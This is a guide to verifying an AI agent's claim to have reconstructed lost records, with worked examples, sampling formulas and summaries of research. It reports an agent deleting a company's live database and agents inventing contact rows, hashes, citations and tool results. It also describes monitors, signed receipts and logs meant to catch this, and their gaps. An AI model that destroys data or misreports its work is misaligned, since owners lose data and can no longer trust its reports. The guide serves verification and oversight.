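For a list of people, a simple count often gives a usable limit. Take a hypothetical version of the Village's contact list, in which an agent claims to have rebuilt 93 contacts from its mailbox. The mailbox turns out to hold eight addresses that belong to people outside the team. The agent can then recover at most:

8 / 93 ≈ 8.6%

At least 85 of the 93 rows need another source. If the agent can't name one, the owner doesn't need to contact anyone on the list to reject the claim that the agent rebuilt the whole list from the mailbox.

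The other eight people may not have been on the list either. Finding an address in the mailbox only shows that its owner exchanged messages with the agent or was mentioned in a message. If five of the eight had signed up, the true recovery rate would be 5.4%, and if none had, it would be zero.

Counting cells instead of rows usually lowers the ceiling further. If the lost list had columns for name, email, phone number and sign-up date, it had 93 × 4 = 372 cells. Eight people's names and email addresses would fill 16 of them, or 4.3%. A second source raises the ceiling only by the people it adds. If a calendar lists ten attendees and six are already among the eight, the two sources cover 12 people, and the ceiling on rows is 12/93, or about 12.9%. Adding eight and ten would count six people twice and give 19.4%.

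The number 93 also needs a source. If it appears only in the agent's notes, there may never have been a real list, so 8.6% isn't an estimate of how much of one survives. The calculation still shows that the agent's account is internally inconsistent.

### Where rebuilding works

A complete copy is the best thing to find, and people sometimes give up on finding one too early. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, believed the backups were gone too. The hosting company, Railway, also indicated at first that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Two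 days later Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. As with the Replit rollback, data that seemed lost could be recovered, so it's worth asking the provider before concluding that nothing survives.

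The two days in between are an example of partial rebuilding. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. This recovered real data, because other systems had recorded those facts when each booking was made. The recovery was inherently incomplete, because a payment record can show who paid and when without showing which car they reserved, and a booking with no payment, calendar entry or email would have been impossible to rebuild this way.

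Backups expire, so the owner should look for them soon. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If the studio used such a schedule and deleted its list five weeks ago, the daily and weekly copies would be gone, and a monthly copy would help only if Railway made it while the list existed. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan get seven days of history for a live database.

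Version history can restore an earlier state of a file, and some database logs record every change before the database applies it. If the log holds the full text of each row, someone can replay it and rebuild the table exactly. An entry that reads only "12 rows added on 4 May" shows that the data existed, but nobody can rebuild the rows from it.

Message headers, which give a message's sender, recipients and date, are another good source. If the studio sent one reminder to everyone on the list, the recipient lines may still contain every address. They won't contain phone numbers or deposits, and the owner has to know that the reminder went to the whole list.

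Arithmetic can sometimes restore a missing value when no copy of it exists. Suppose the studio had five invoices totaling $1,000, and the four that survive add up to $820. The fifth must have been for $180, provided that the total comes from an independent record, such as a bank deposit, and the owner knows there were exactly five invoices. If a $240 invoice also goes missing, the remaining three add up to $580, so the missing two must add up to $420. They could be $180 and $240, $20 and $400, or many other pairs. An agent that fills in both amounts has made up the split, even though its table will still add up to $1,000.

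### Datasets that a model has memorised

A model can sometimes rebuild a dataset without any file because the data is in its weights. In that case, *W* contains information about *X*, so the inequality allows the recovery.

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested models for memorised data by showing them several consecutive rows from a random place in a dataset and asking for the next row word for word. Nobody can guess the exact measurements in a row, so a model that keeps getting them right must have seen them before. GPT-4 could generate all of Iris, a table of flower measurements, and all of Wine, a table of chemical analyses. For two other popular datasets, on incomes and housing, it had memorised only the opening rows, which people often print in tutorials. The researchers found no sign of memorisation for datasets released after the models' training, or for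 a credit dataset that people had to register to download.

A newer model shows the same thing. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 every row of a dataset except those in one category, such as one species of iris, and asked it to classify the withheld rows. A method that learns only from the rows it is given should never choose a category it hasn't seen, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude classified almost all the withheld rows correctly in the iris and breast cancer datasets. But it only had to recall the categories, which is easier than reproducing the measurements.

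A model can remember some parts of a dataset better than others. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) examined MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings. Given a film's ID number, GPT-4o produced the right title 80.76% of the time, but it recovered only 16.52% of the user profiles and 9.37% of the records of which users rated which films.

Even those lower figures may be too high. The smallest model in the study, Llama-3.2 1B, got only 1.93% of the titles right but 10.98% of the profiles, which is hard to explain by memory alone. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) found much lower recall. It gave three open models all but the last of each user's ratings and asked for the missing one, and they recalled between 0.03% and 0.22%. The models and prompts differed, so these results don't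 establish how much a typical model has memorized about individual users. An agent that recites the film titles correctly may still be inventing the users who rated them.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) shows that a model can regenerate even a book from a single genuine passage if it has highly memorised the book. The researchers warn that heavy memorisation doesn't guarantee that this will work.

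These cases all involve repetition. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models on text containing biographies of made-up people, some inserted once and others up to 256 times. After 16 copies, an 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail when the prompt contained most of the biography, but accuracy fell sharply when the prompt gave only the person's name. The same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set. In a smaller model, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had left no measurable memory by the end.

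Private contact details are rarely repeated that often. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose training text is public, so they could check what each had seen. When given the passage that came just before an email address or phone number in training, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In most of these successes, the passage already contained nearly the whole answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two.

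When the prompt instead gave personal details such as a name, the models recovered at most 0.06% of email addresses. About 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, typically made from the person's name. The models could also produce addresses that had never been in their training text. Many of the correct answers were therefore guesses rather than memories. These models are small and old, and larger ones memorise more, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current agents.

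The model's weights can't contain the studio's list, however large the model is, because people signed up last month, after the model's training had ended, and the list was never public. An agent's claim to remember a public dataset is more believable, but the owner can just download the original.

### From evidence to a verdict

The owner can now judge the agent's claim without having read the agent's table. If the evidence supports only some of the rows, she should accept those and leave the others blank.

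| What the checks found | Example from the studio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A complete copy, or sources that determine every value | A backup contains the sign-up file | Rebuildable |
| Proof that the data existed, and sources for some rows or columns | The instructor remembers the list, and a reminder email shows nine of the twelve addresses | Partly rebuildable |
| Proof that the data existed, but the remaining evidence fits many different versions | A log records that someone saved twelve rows, but not what was in them | Not rebuildable |
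| A positive reason to think nobody made the data, and a good search that found nothing | The instructor says nobody wrote the names down, and the sign-up form has no responses | Never existed; any list made now is a new one |
| No sign of the data, but a search that could easily have missed it | The agent searched one folder and also missed a file known to be there | Not rebuildable for now; search again before deciding whether it existed |

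## Trace each record to a source

If at least some of the data could be rebuilt, the owner can now check the agent's table row by row. She needs to establish each record's provenance, which means its documented source and the steps by which it reached the table. To do this, she needs both the source itself and the trace of what the agent did.

### What to require for every row

Each row needs a source identifier (such as the sender and date of an email), a location within the source (a page, line or cell), and an exact quote from that location.

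The fragment matters because a model can easily make up a location. For *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped two columns and some rows in a table of facts taken from ten documents, which made 40 cells wrong, and asked a language model to check the table. The model accepted all 40 and cited page numbers for them. It also accepted three of four unrelated text excerpts and cited page numbers for two of those.

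The owner should open the source herself, in her own mailbox or folder, rather than rely on a copy from the agent. She should also check that the source is older than the agent's table and that the agent didn't write it.

A text search can do much of the matching. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests the quotes that models give for medical claims, accepts an exact match or one that differs only in formatting, such as capitals, spacing and dashes. It also accepts a quote with an ellipsis if the pieces appear in the source in the same order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two others. The owner should still read what the ellipsis leaves out, because "Put me down … for Saturday's workshop" could omit "if I'm back in town".

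A failed match doesn't always mean that the quote is invented. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a search for 5,427,588 quotes about plants and animals, 90.12% of which appeared word for word in the source text. Some of the others were genuine but came from a text field that the search didn't cover, or contained quotation marks that the database stored differently. A successful match doesn't show that the quote supports the recorded value. For example, an agent could list someone as attending and cite a real message from them that says "I can't make Saturday".

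Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test of support. Let *T* be the full text, *Q* the question, *P* the cited lines and *L* the model. The lines pass if the model gives an equivalent answer from them alone:

*L*(*P*, *Q*) ≡ *L*(*T*, *Q*)

When the researchers asked three older models to name the lines behind an answer, the lines passed the test in only 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. An agent's citation therefore isn't proof and still needs to be checked. The test also needs a control that repeats the question with no lines, because a model that can answer from memory might give the same answer whatever lines it sees.

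Some values don't appear in any source because the agent calculated them. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) warns that text matching isn't enough when an agent has paraphrased, summarised or combined its evidence. For these values, the agent should list the inputs and the calculation, so that "$60 in deposits" comes with the three emails that each confirm $20.

### Five rows and one complete record

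Suppose some people did sign up for the workshop by email, and the agent delivers five rows, each with a name, an email address and a citation.

| Row | What the agent cites | What the owner finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana Ortiz | Dana's email of 3 May, line 1: "Please put me down for Saturday's workshop" | The email contains the sentence and came from the address in the row | Sourced; keep |
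| 2. Ravi Shah | Dana's email of 3 May, line 4: "Ravi Shah from my office is coming too" | The sentence is there, but Ravi's address isn't; the agent copied the pattern of Dana's | Address inferred; keep the name and leave the address blank |
| 3. Lena Fox | Lena's email of 5 May, line 2: "Count me in for Saturday" | The email exists, but it asks about renting the kiln and doesn't contain the sentence | Not in the cited source; reject |
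| 4. Tom Reed | "Studio records" | There is no file, location or fragment to check | No source; reject |
| 5. D. Ortiz | Dana's email of 4 May, line 1: "See you on Saturday" | This is a second email from the same person and address | Duplicate; merge with row 1 |

The agent reported five sign-ups, but the evidence supports two people and one email address. If the owner had checked only that the cited emails existed, she would have accepted four of the five rows. Row 3 is the most misleading because its sender and date are correct. The email it cites is no evidence that Lena signed up, though she may still have attended.

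Two rows with the same address may belong to a couple who share a mailbox, so the owner should read the messages before merging the rows. Sources that are copies of each other, such as an email and a forwarded version, count as one. Software finds such copies reliably only if the wording has barely changed. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) tested a filter for republished web articles. It recognised every copy after light edits to about 15% of the wording, 40% of copies after edits to about 30%, and none after heavier rewriting.

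### Compare the agent's account with the trace

The owner can check the source to see whether a value exists, but she needs the trace to see whether the agent got it from there. She, or someone who can read the trace for her, should find the call that fetched the data and check that it ran, what data it requested, how many rows it returned and whether the result was complete.

Agents sometimes report results from tools that never ran. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the 13 agents did this in 0% to 42.5% of their traces, partly because the test software tended to close tasks early. People who read only the answers can miss it. Three people in the study graded answers against task descriptions, while a program compared the answers with the correct tool results. The program disagreed with the majority of the graders on 18 of 85 traces. The tool results supported the program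 in 16 of these cases and the graders in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result.

A call can also run but fetch the wrong data. When the researchers changed one detail of an agent's first call, such as replacing London with Manchester, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Searching the trace for the temperature alone would find a match, even though it is for the wrong city. For the sign-up list, the owner should check which folder and dates the agent searched.

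She should also check which file the agent read. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents a chemistry simulator that saved its results in a long report and could also write selected figures to a second file. When they had to open the report themselves, three GPT models left it unopened in 42–60% of runs and often answered from the second file instead. That file held the same values with more digits, which the models often cut off instead of rounding, so 2.75065 became 2.750 when the report gave 2.751. Telling the agents to answer from the report almost eliminated the problem. The second file still came from the simulator, which limited the harm. If the studio's agent had typed a file itself and read it back, the file would contain whatever the agent had made up.

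The software may cut off a long result before the agent sees it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' setups, reports could reach 846,800 characters, but the agent received at most 100,000, less than 12% of the longest. Signs of a cut-off include a truncation notice, a last line that stops partway through a record, and a row count that exactly equals a limit such as 100.

If the agent says it saved or imported records, the owner can compare the system before and after. In their tests, Pysklo and colleagues list every added, deleted and changed row, then compare the list with the expected changes and number of rows. Any unexplained change counts as a failure. Totals alone can mislead, because a mailing list that grows from 40 contacts to 46 may have gained six, or gained twelve and lost six old ones.

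### Recompute counts and hashes

The owner should count the rows and the different people herself instead of accepting the agent's figures. The five-row table lists only four different people, even before she rejects any.

A reported hash also needs to be recomputed from the file, since an agent can write a plausible hash for a file that doesn't exist, as o3 did in the Village. Even a correct hash doesn't show that the contents are true, because a table of twelve invented people also has a valid hash. Hashes are most useful if someone recorded the original file's hash before the file was lost, in a place where the agent couldn't change it. If the rebuilt file has that hash, it is almost certainly an exact copy of the original.

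A mismatch is harder to interpret, because reordering the rows also changes the hash. Zhang and colleagues reran the agents' simulations and compared 5,009 of the new reports with the stored ones. Of these, 4,971 were identical and the other 38 differed only in the order of their lines. A hash comparison would have flagged those 38 although no value had changed. After a mismatch, the owner should sort both files and compare them line by line. If she has only the old hash, she can't tell from a mismatch what changed.

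### A program that checks answers against tool results

Checking each value by hand is slow, and software can do part of the work. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's final answer in up to four steps:

1. It extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tool results. If none of them appears, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value it can check, it asks the agent to restate the result and checks the new version.
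3. If the answer is a total, average or count, it recomputes the figure from the rows the agent received. It does this before rejecting anything under step 1, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
4. It asks a language model whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked. The model doesn't judge whether the values are true.

When the monitor rejects an answer, it sends the agent a correction, and the agent may revise the answer once. The researchers ran the monitor on the same tasks and faults as in their main experiment, with 2,100 runs for each version.

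| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without step 4 | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The full monitor cut fabrication by more than a third and raised the share of correct answers. The improvement can't all be attributed to the four steps, because the monitor also used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review the agent's work after an error and suggest what to do next. The benefit was also uneven, since Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points but its share of correct answers dropped by 5.7 points.

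The monitor sometimes rejects correct answers. An early version only asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated, and its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. Moving most of the work into code was meant to fix this, but the recomputing step still misinterpreted some tasks, such as those that required converting a total into another unit, and rejected correct answers to them.

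Stricter matching can make matters worse. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tests a rule that blocks any answer containing a number found in no tool result. The rule blocked answers on 62 tasks. Without the rule, the agent got only about 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. Part of the problem was that the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as values.

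The monitor's rule is too lenient for a rebuilt list, because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tool results. The studio's five-row table could pass even if only Dana's row appeared there. Someone checking a list should search the tool results for every row, and should exclude results that only repeat the agent's own writing, such as its memory notes or a file it saved earlier.

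### Real rows and a wrong total

The monitor helped least with partial data, where the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without step 4, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no monitor. The full monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because it starts after an error and a file with missing rows doesn't cause one.

Recomputing doesn't help here either, because a wrong total such as the $32,000 in revenue still matches the rows the agent received.

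The owner can check for missing rows by getting the expected count from another source, such as the database's own row count, the number of responses shown by a sign-up form, or the number of deposits on a bank statement. If the agent received 50 rows and the database holds 100, the owner should reject any total presented as covering all 100. Scaling up a partial total isn't a safe substitute for the missing rows. The agent with the $32,000 total had half the rows, but doubling it gives $64,000, which is $15,250 more than the true total of $48,750.

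Completeness markers also help, but each misses some errors. A closing line such as "end of export" shows that the end of the file arrived, but rows in the middle may be missing. Consecutive order numbers reveal a gap in the middle, but not orders missing from the end. A row count can match even when some rows are wrong. If the sign-up form showed five responses, the studio's five-row table would match that count despite its duplicate and two unsupported rows.

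*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that auditors therefore check in both directions. They trace recorded events to evidence to test whether the events happened, and they trace independent evidence to the records to test whether anything is missing. After tracing the agent's rows to emails, the owner should check that each sign-up email in her inbox has a row in the table.

### Signed tool receipts

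A language model can write text that looks like a tool result, so a trace needs evidence that the tool call happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent issues a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts from the output, and hashes of the input and the raw output. The software signs it with a secret key that the model never sees. If an agent cites a call that never happened, the invention can be detected because the call has no valid receipt.

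A program then compares the agent's statements with the receipts. If the agent reports twelve sign-ups, the receipt should show twelve results, and if it reports finding nothing, the receipt should show zero. Basu tested this check on 1,800 artificial cases, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented web sources. It raised a false alarm in 4% of the clean cases. The overall detection rate of 91% looks slightly high, because the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average about 87%. Errors in real use may also be harder to catch than planted ones.

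Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but in the published layout the signature doesn't cover that number or the key facts. A careful checker would therefore recount the results from the raw output, whose hash the signature covers.

Maxwell's system signs receipts in a separate program between the agent and its tools. Each receipt records whether the call ran and whether the tool reported success, which distinguishes a call that the tool rejected in advance from one that ran and failed. The system classified all 40 test calls correctly and detected all 200 altered receipts. It covers only calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the internet could bypass it.

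Comparing receipts with an agent's prose proved harder. In 60 live tests, Maxwell's system caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound replies. Seven of those false alarms were honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed. Each flag prompts the agent to try again, which could lead it to abandon the honest answer the owner needs.

A valid receipt shows that a call happened and what the tool returned, but that data may be false or incomplete. Maxwell points out that a faulty tool produces a correctly signed receipt for false data. The read that returned half the revenue rows would also get a valid receipt marked successful, and so would a search of the wrong folder that found nothing.

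### Logs that reveal later changes

Receipts and traces can change after the event, so some systems keep them in a tamper-evident log. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry stores a hash computed from the previous entry's hash, its own position *n* and its contents *r*:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *r*ₙ)

Changing entry 5 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in entry 6. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, so the protection depends on keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. An owner can't assume her agent's log has this protection. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

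A log can be false or incomplete from the start, even if nobody alters it later. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and then made the software write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because nobody had changed them after they were written.

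Gaps also arise without any interference. The researchers found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left some of the model's tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected these calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. Nothing in those logs was false, but they looked complete.

The researchers' solution is a second record that the agent's software can't alter. It logs what passes between the software and the model, and which processes the software starts. They compared the two records in both directions and found 64 of 66 planted changes. The check for added text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, and the check for omissions flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent had left real gaps. Reading a log without a second record to compare it with works much less well. In a separate test, one of the better model readers noticed 49%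 of altered logs, and a majority of human readers noticed 37%. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The studio owner probably has no such second record, but her email provider's log can partly serve as one if the agent can't write to it. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail server shows four. The fourth came from an account that people also use, so the records can't show whether the agent sent it. Zhao would call a claim about that email undecidable, and advises auditors to name the missing record that would have decided it.

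## Test a sample of records against the world

The owner can trace every row to a source if the table is short and the inbox is complete. If the sources are gone or there are thousands of them, she can test a random sample of rows instead. She traces each sampled row to its source if the source still exists. Otherwise she has to compare the row with the world, for example by finding out whether an email address belongs to the person named beside it.

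### Let chance choose the rows

Rows that the agent picks as examples prove very little. Suppose it presents a list of 93 contacts, eight from real messages and 85 invented. It can take five examples from the eight real ones, and all five will pass. If the owner drew five rows at random, the chance that all of them were real would be about one in 930,000.

Checking the top of the table has the same weakness, because an agent may start with the people it found and invent the rest once its sources run out. After the agent has delivered its final table, the owner should number the rows and use a spreadsheet to pick some at random. She can leave out any rows she has already traced.

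### How many rows to check

Let *f* be the share of rows that are invented. A row drawn at random is real with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent draws are all real with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one invented row is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

When 19 of 93 rows are invented, *f* is about 0.204, and a sample of ten includes at least one invented row about 90% of the time.

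This formula is slightly too low because it allows the same row to come up twice. In practice the owner checks ten different rows, and each real row she sets aside leaves a larger share of invented ones behind. For a list of *N* rows with *b* invented, the exact chance is:

1 − [(*N* − *b*)/*N* × (*N* − *b* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *b* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

In the example, the product of the fractions from 74/93 to 65/84 is 0.089, so the sample will include at least one invented row about 91% of the time. In Excel, HYPGEOM.DIST(0, 10, 19, 93, FALSE) gives 0.089 directly.

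| Invented rows out of 93 | Chance that 10 rows include one (first formula) | Exact chance | Rows needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 10.8% | 89 |
| 5 | 42.5% | 44.1% | 42 |
| 10 | 67.9% | 69.9% | 23 |
| 19 | 89.8% | 91.1% | 13 |
| 47 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 5 |

Checking a small sample will therefore usually expose a list that is mostly invented, but it can easily miss a few bad rows. If five rows are invented, the owner has to check nearly half the list to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one wrong row could do harm, such as when she is about to send refunds, she should check every row.

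*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives a shortcut for calculating the last column, developed for deciding how many election precincts to recount to detect tampering. If *b* of *N* rows are invented, checking *N*(1 − e^(−3/*b*)) rows gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented row. For 93 rows with five invented, that is 93 × 0.4512 = 41.96, or 42 rows. For lists of up to 5,000 items, the result was never more than four items too high, and it was one too low only in a few cases with a single bad item.

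The sample size depends much more on the share of bad rows than on the length of the list. A list of 93 rows with three invented ones takes 59 checks. According to *Planning*, a chapter of an online textbook on audit sampling, a list of 1,000 with 30 bad items takes 94. That is only about 60% more checks for a list more than ten times as long. A fixed rule such as "check 1% of the rows" bases the sample size on length alone, and would mean checking only one row in the list of 93.

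### When no row fails, and when one does

If the owner checks *n* rows and all of them pass, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 3/*n* on the share of invented rows. This limit is approximately the share *f* at which a sample of *n* rows would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* for small *f*, *f* is about 3/*n*. After 30 clean rows, the limit is about 10%.

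For very small samples, the rule sets the limit too high. After ten clean rows it gives 30%, or 28 of the 93 rows, while the exact formula gives 22. By either figure, many rows could still be invented. The limit means only that a list with more invented rows than this would rarely produce such a clean sample, not that the list has a 95% probability of being sound.

Auditors call this method discovery sampling. *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the US Government Accountability Office, tells the agency's evaluators to decide in advance what error rate would be intolerable, then examine items until they find an error or finish the sample. In its example, if five of 500 items are wrong, a sample of 225 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding an error doesn't prove that the error rate is at least as high as the intolerable one, although the manual says it does. If only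 one of the 500 items were wrong, the sample would still include it 45% of the time.

One invented row is enough to prove that the agent made up data, so the owner should then check every row or reject the list. A small sample is too imprecise to estimate how much of the list is bad. If four out of ten rows fail, the best estimate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%.

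### The test has to recognise an invented row

All these numbers assume, as Rivest states, that the test is always right. If it detects only a share *s* of the invented rows it checks, the first formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ. With 19 invented rows and a test that detects half of them, the chance of catching one in a sample of ten drops from 90% to 66%. If the test detects none, the chance is zero however many rows she checks.

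A test can also wrongly reject real rows. If it rejects 5% of them, about 40% of ten-row samples will have at least one rejected row even when every row in the list is real. So the owner should look into a failed row before drawing any conclusion from it.

For contact details, most of the quick tests spot only careless inventions.

| Test | What it can catch | What passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved domains and phone ranges | Standard placeholders, such as an address at example.com | Any invention that avoids them |
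| Domain lookup | Addresses at a domain nobody has registered | An invented name at a real domain |
| Mail-server lookup | Domains that don't accept email | An invented name at a domain that does |
| Official directory | Wrong details for a business or a registered professional | A real contact who was never on the list |
| The person's own confirmation | Nearly everything, if the person replies | A mistaken or merely polite "yes" |

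Internet standards reserve example.com, example.org, example.net and every domain ending in .test or .invalid, so that nobody's real address appears in documentation by accident. In North America, the numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 in each area code are reserved for fictional use. A row containing one of these domains or numbers is almost certainly useless as a contact, but the agent didn't always invent it, since people who don't want calls sometimes put fictional numbers on real forms.

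Anyone can look up whether an email address's domain, the part after the @ sign, exists and which servers receive its mail. If the domain doesn't exist, the address can't work today, though it may have worked before a small business closed. These lookups don't check the part before the @ sign, so every invented Gmail address passes both, and most of the studio's customers probably use Gmail or a similar provider. Asking the mail server about a particular mailbox is also unreliable, because many servers accept messages for any name and sort them out later.

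The owner can check organisations against an official directory, but private customers are rarely in any directory. She can also compare a supplier's number with the one on the supplier's website, provided she finds the website herself and doesn't follow a link from the agent. A match shows that the supplier exists, but not that it was on the lost list, because the agent could have copied the row from the same website.

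### A real phone number for the wrong business

A working phone number can belong to a stranger. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, describes the case of Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer. In August 2026 an angry woman messaged him on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an order from an online pharmacy. When he said he had nothing to do with it, she sent a screenshot of a conversation in which Google's Gemini Flash had given his number as the pharmacy's.

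Between August and October, Fernando received at least eight such calls and messages. One person wanted a used mountain bike and included his height and budget. Others asked about an order of mangoes in Toledo and where to take a car for cleaning. Gemini Flash had usually supplied the number in the cases Fernando could trace. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

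Nobody has established where the number came from. Fernando has had it since 2021 and suspects a company used it before him. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini also thinks it may have appeared on business pages that ended up in training data. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies AI at Cambridge and Valencia, suggests the models may have generated it without such a source, because the digits they produce aren't perfectly random and some combinations recur. Google also said the number might be a hallucination.

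A Google search for the number found nothing. That is some evidence against the old listing as the source, but the page could have disappeared since the models were trained. A shared source would explain why two companies' models gave out the same number more easily than two separate accidents would. But one old listing would better explain the models giving the number for a single wrong business than for a pharmacy, a bike shop and a restaurant.

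Delivery of a message is no evidence that a contact record is correct, though a bounce is fairly good evidence that it's wrong. Fernando's number has the right format, it rings, and WhatsApp delivers messages to it. Every automated test would have passed it as the pharmacy's number, and only his reply showed that it was wrong. Most of the email addresses that the Village's agents made up for charities bounced, but an invented Gmail address built from a common name may well reach somebody.

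Another check is to look for a phone number that appears beside several unrelated people or businesses, since at most one of those rows is likely to be right.

### Ask without troubling strangers

Asking the person is the best test, but it has drawbacks. If most of the list is invented, most of the messages that arrive will reach people who never heard of the studio. A message can also reveal something private. One woman who thought she was writing to a clinic sent Fernando a question about a gynaecological treatment, with her name and photograph attached. A clinic that wrote to unverified numbers to confirm appointments would likewise reveal its patients' private information to strangers.

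So the owner should write only to the people in her sample, one at a time, and leave out whatever the table says about them. She might write, "We are checking our records. Have you booked anything with us this spring, and if so, what?" An open question is also a better test than "Did you sign up for the workshop on 9 May?", because only someone who signed up can supply the date. She shouldn't advertise the next workshop in the same message. In the EU, marketing by email generally requires the recipient's prior consent, and a row that an agent may have invented is not a record of consent.

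Uploading all 93 rows to a commercial address checker would be quicker, but it would give personal data to another company and mostly repeat the domain and server lookups. If someone asks where the studio got their details, the owner should tell them and delete the row. According to Radar Digital, Fernando can use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number.

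People usually don't answer such messages, and silence shouldn't count as a pass. If the owner writes to ten people and four confirm their details, she has verified only four rows. The six who didn't answer may also differ from the four who did, since a stranger has less reason to reply than a customer.

### Plant records with known answers

The owner can measure how reliable an agent is by asking it about people whose status she already knows. Suppose she uses bank deposits the agent has never seen to identify ten people who signed up. She adds ten people she knows didn't, shuffles the twenty names, and asks the agent for each person's sign-up date, without hinting that some may not have signed up. She counts a correct date for someone who signed up as a hit, and any date for someone who didn't as a false alarm.

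The two counts mean little separately. Nine hits out of ten sound impressive, but if the agent also supplies dates for eight of the ten absent people, it answers almost regardless of the facts. How much an answer is worth depends on the ratio of the two rates:

| Hits | False alarms | Ratio | Chance that a person was on the list, if it was 50% before the agent said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.1 | 53% |
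| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not defined | High, but ten names are too few to say how high |

The last agent is useful even though it missed most of the participants, because it left a blank when it had nothing. But by the rule of three, zero false alarms in ten tries are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 30%.

The planted names have to be as plausible as the real ones, or the agent may reject them for sounding odd. If the agent has access to the deposits, a hit shows only that it can copy and doesn't support a claim to have rebuilt a list from other material.

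The owner can also use planted rows to test whoever does the checking. If an assistant is verifying sampled rows, she can slip in ten rows she made up. If the assistant approves four of them, it catches about 60% of invented rows, and she can use 0.6 for *s* in the formula above.

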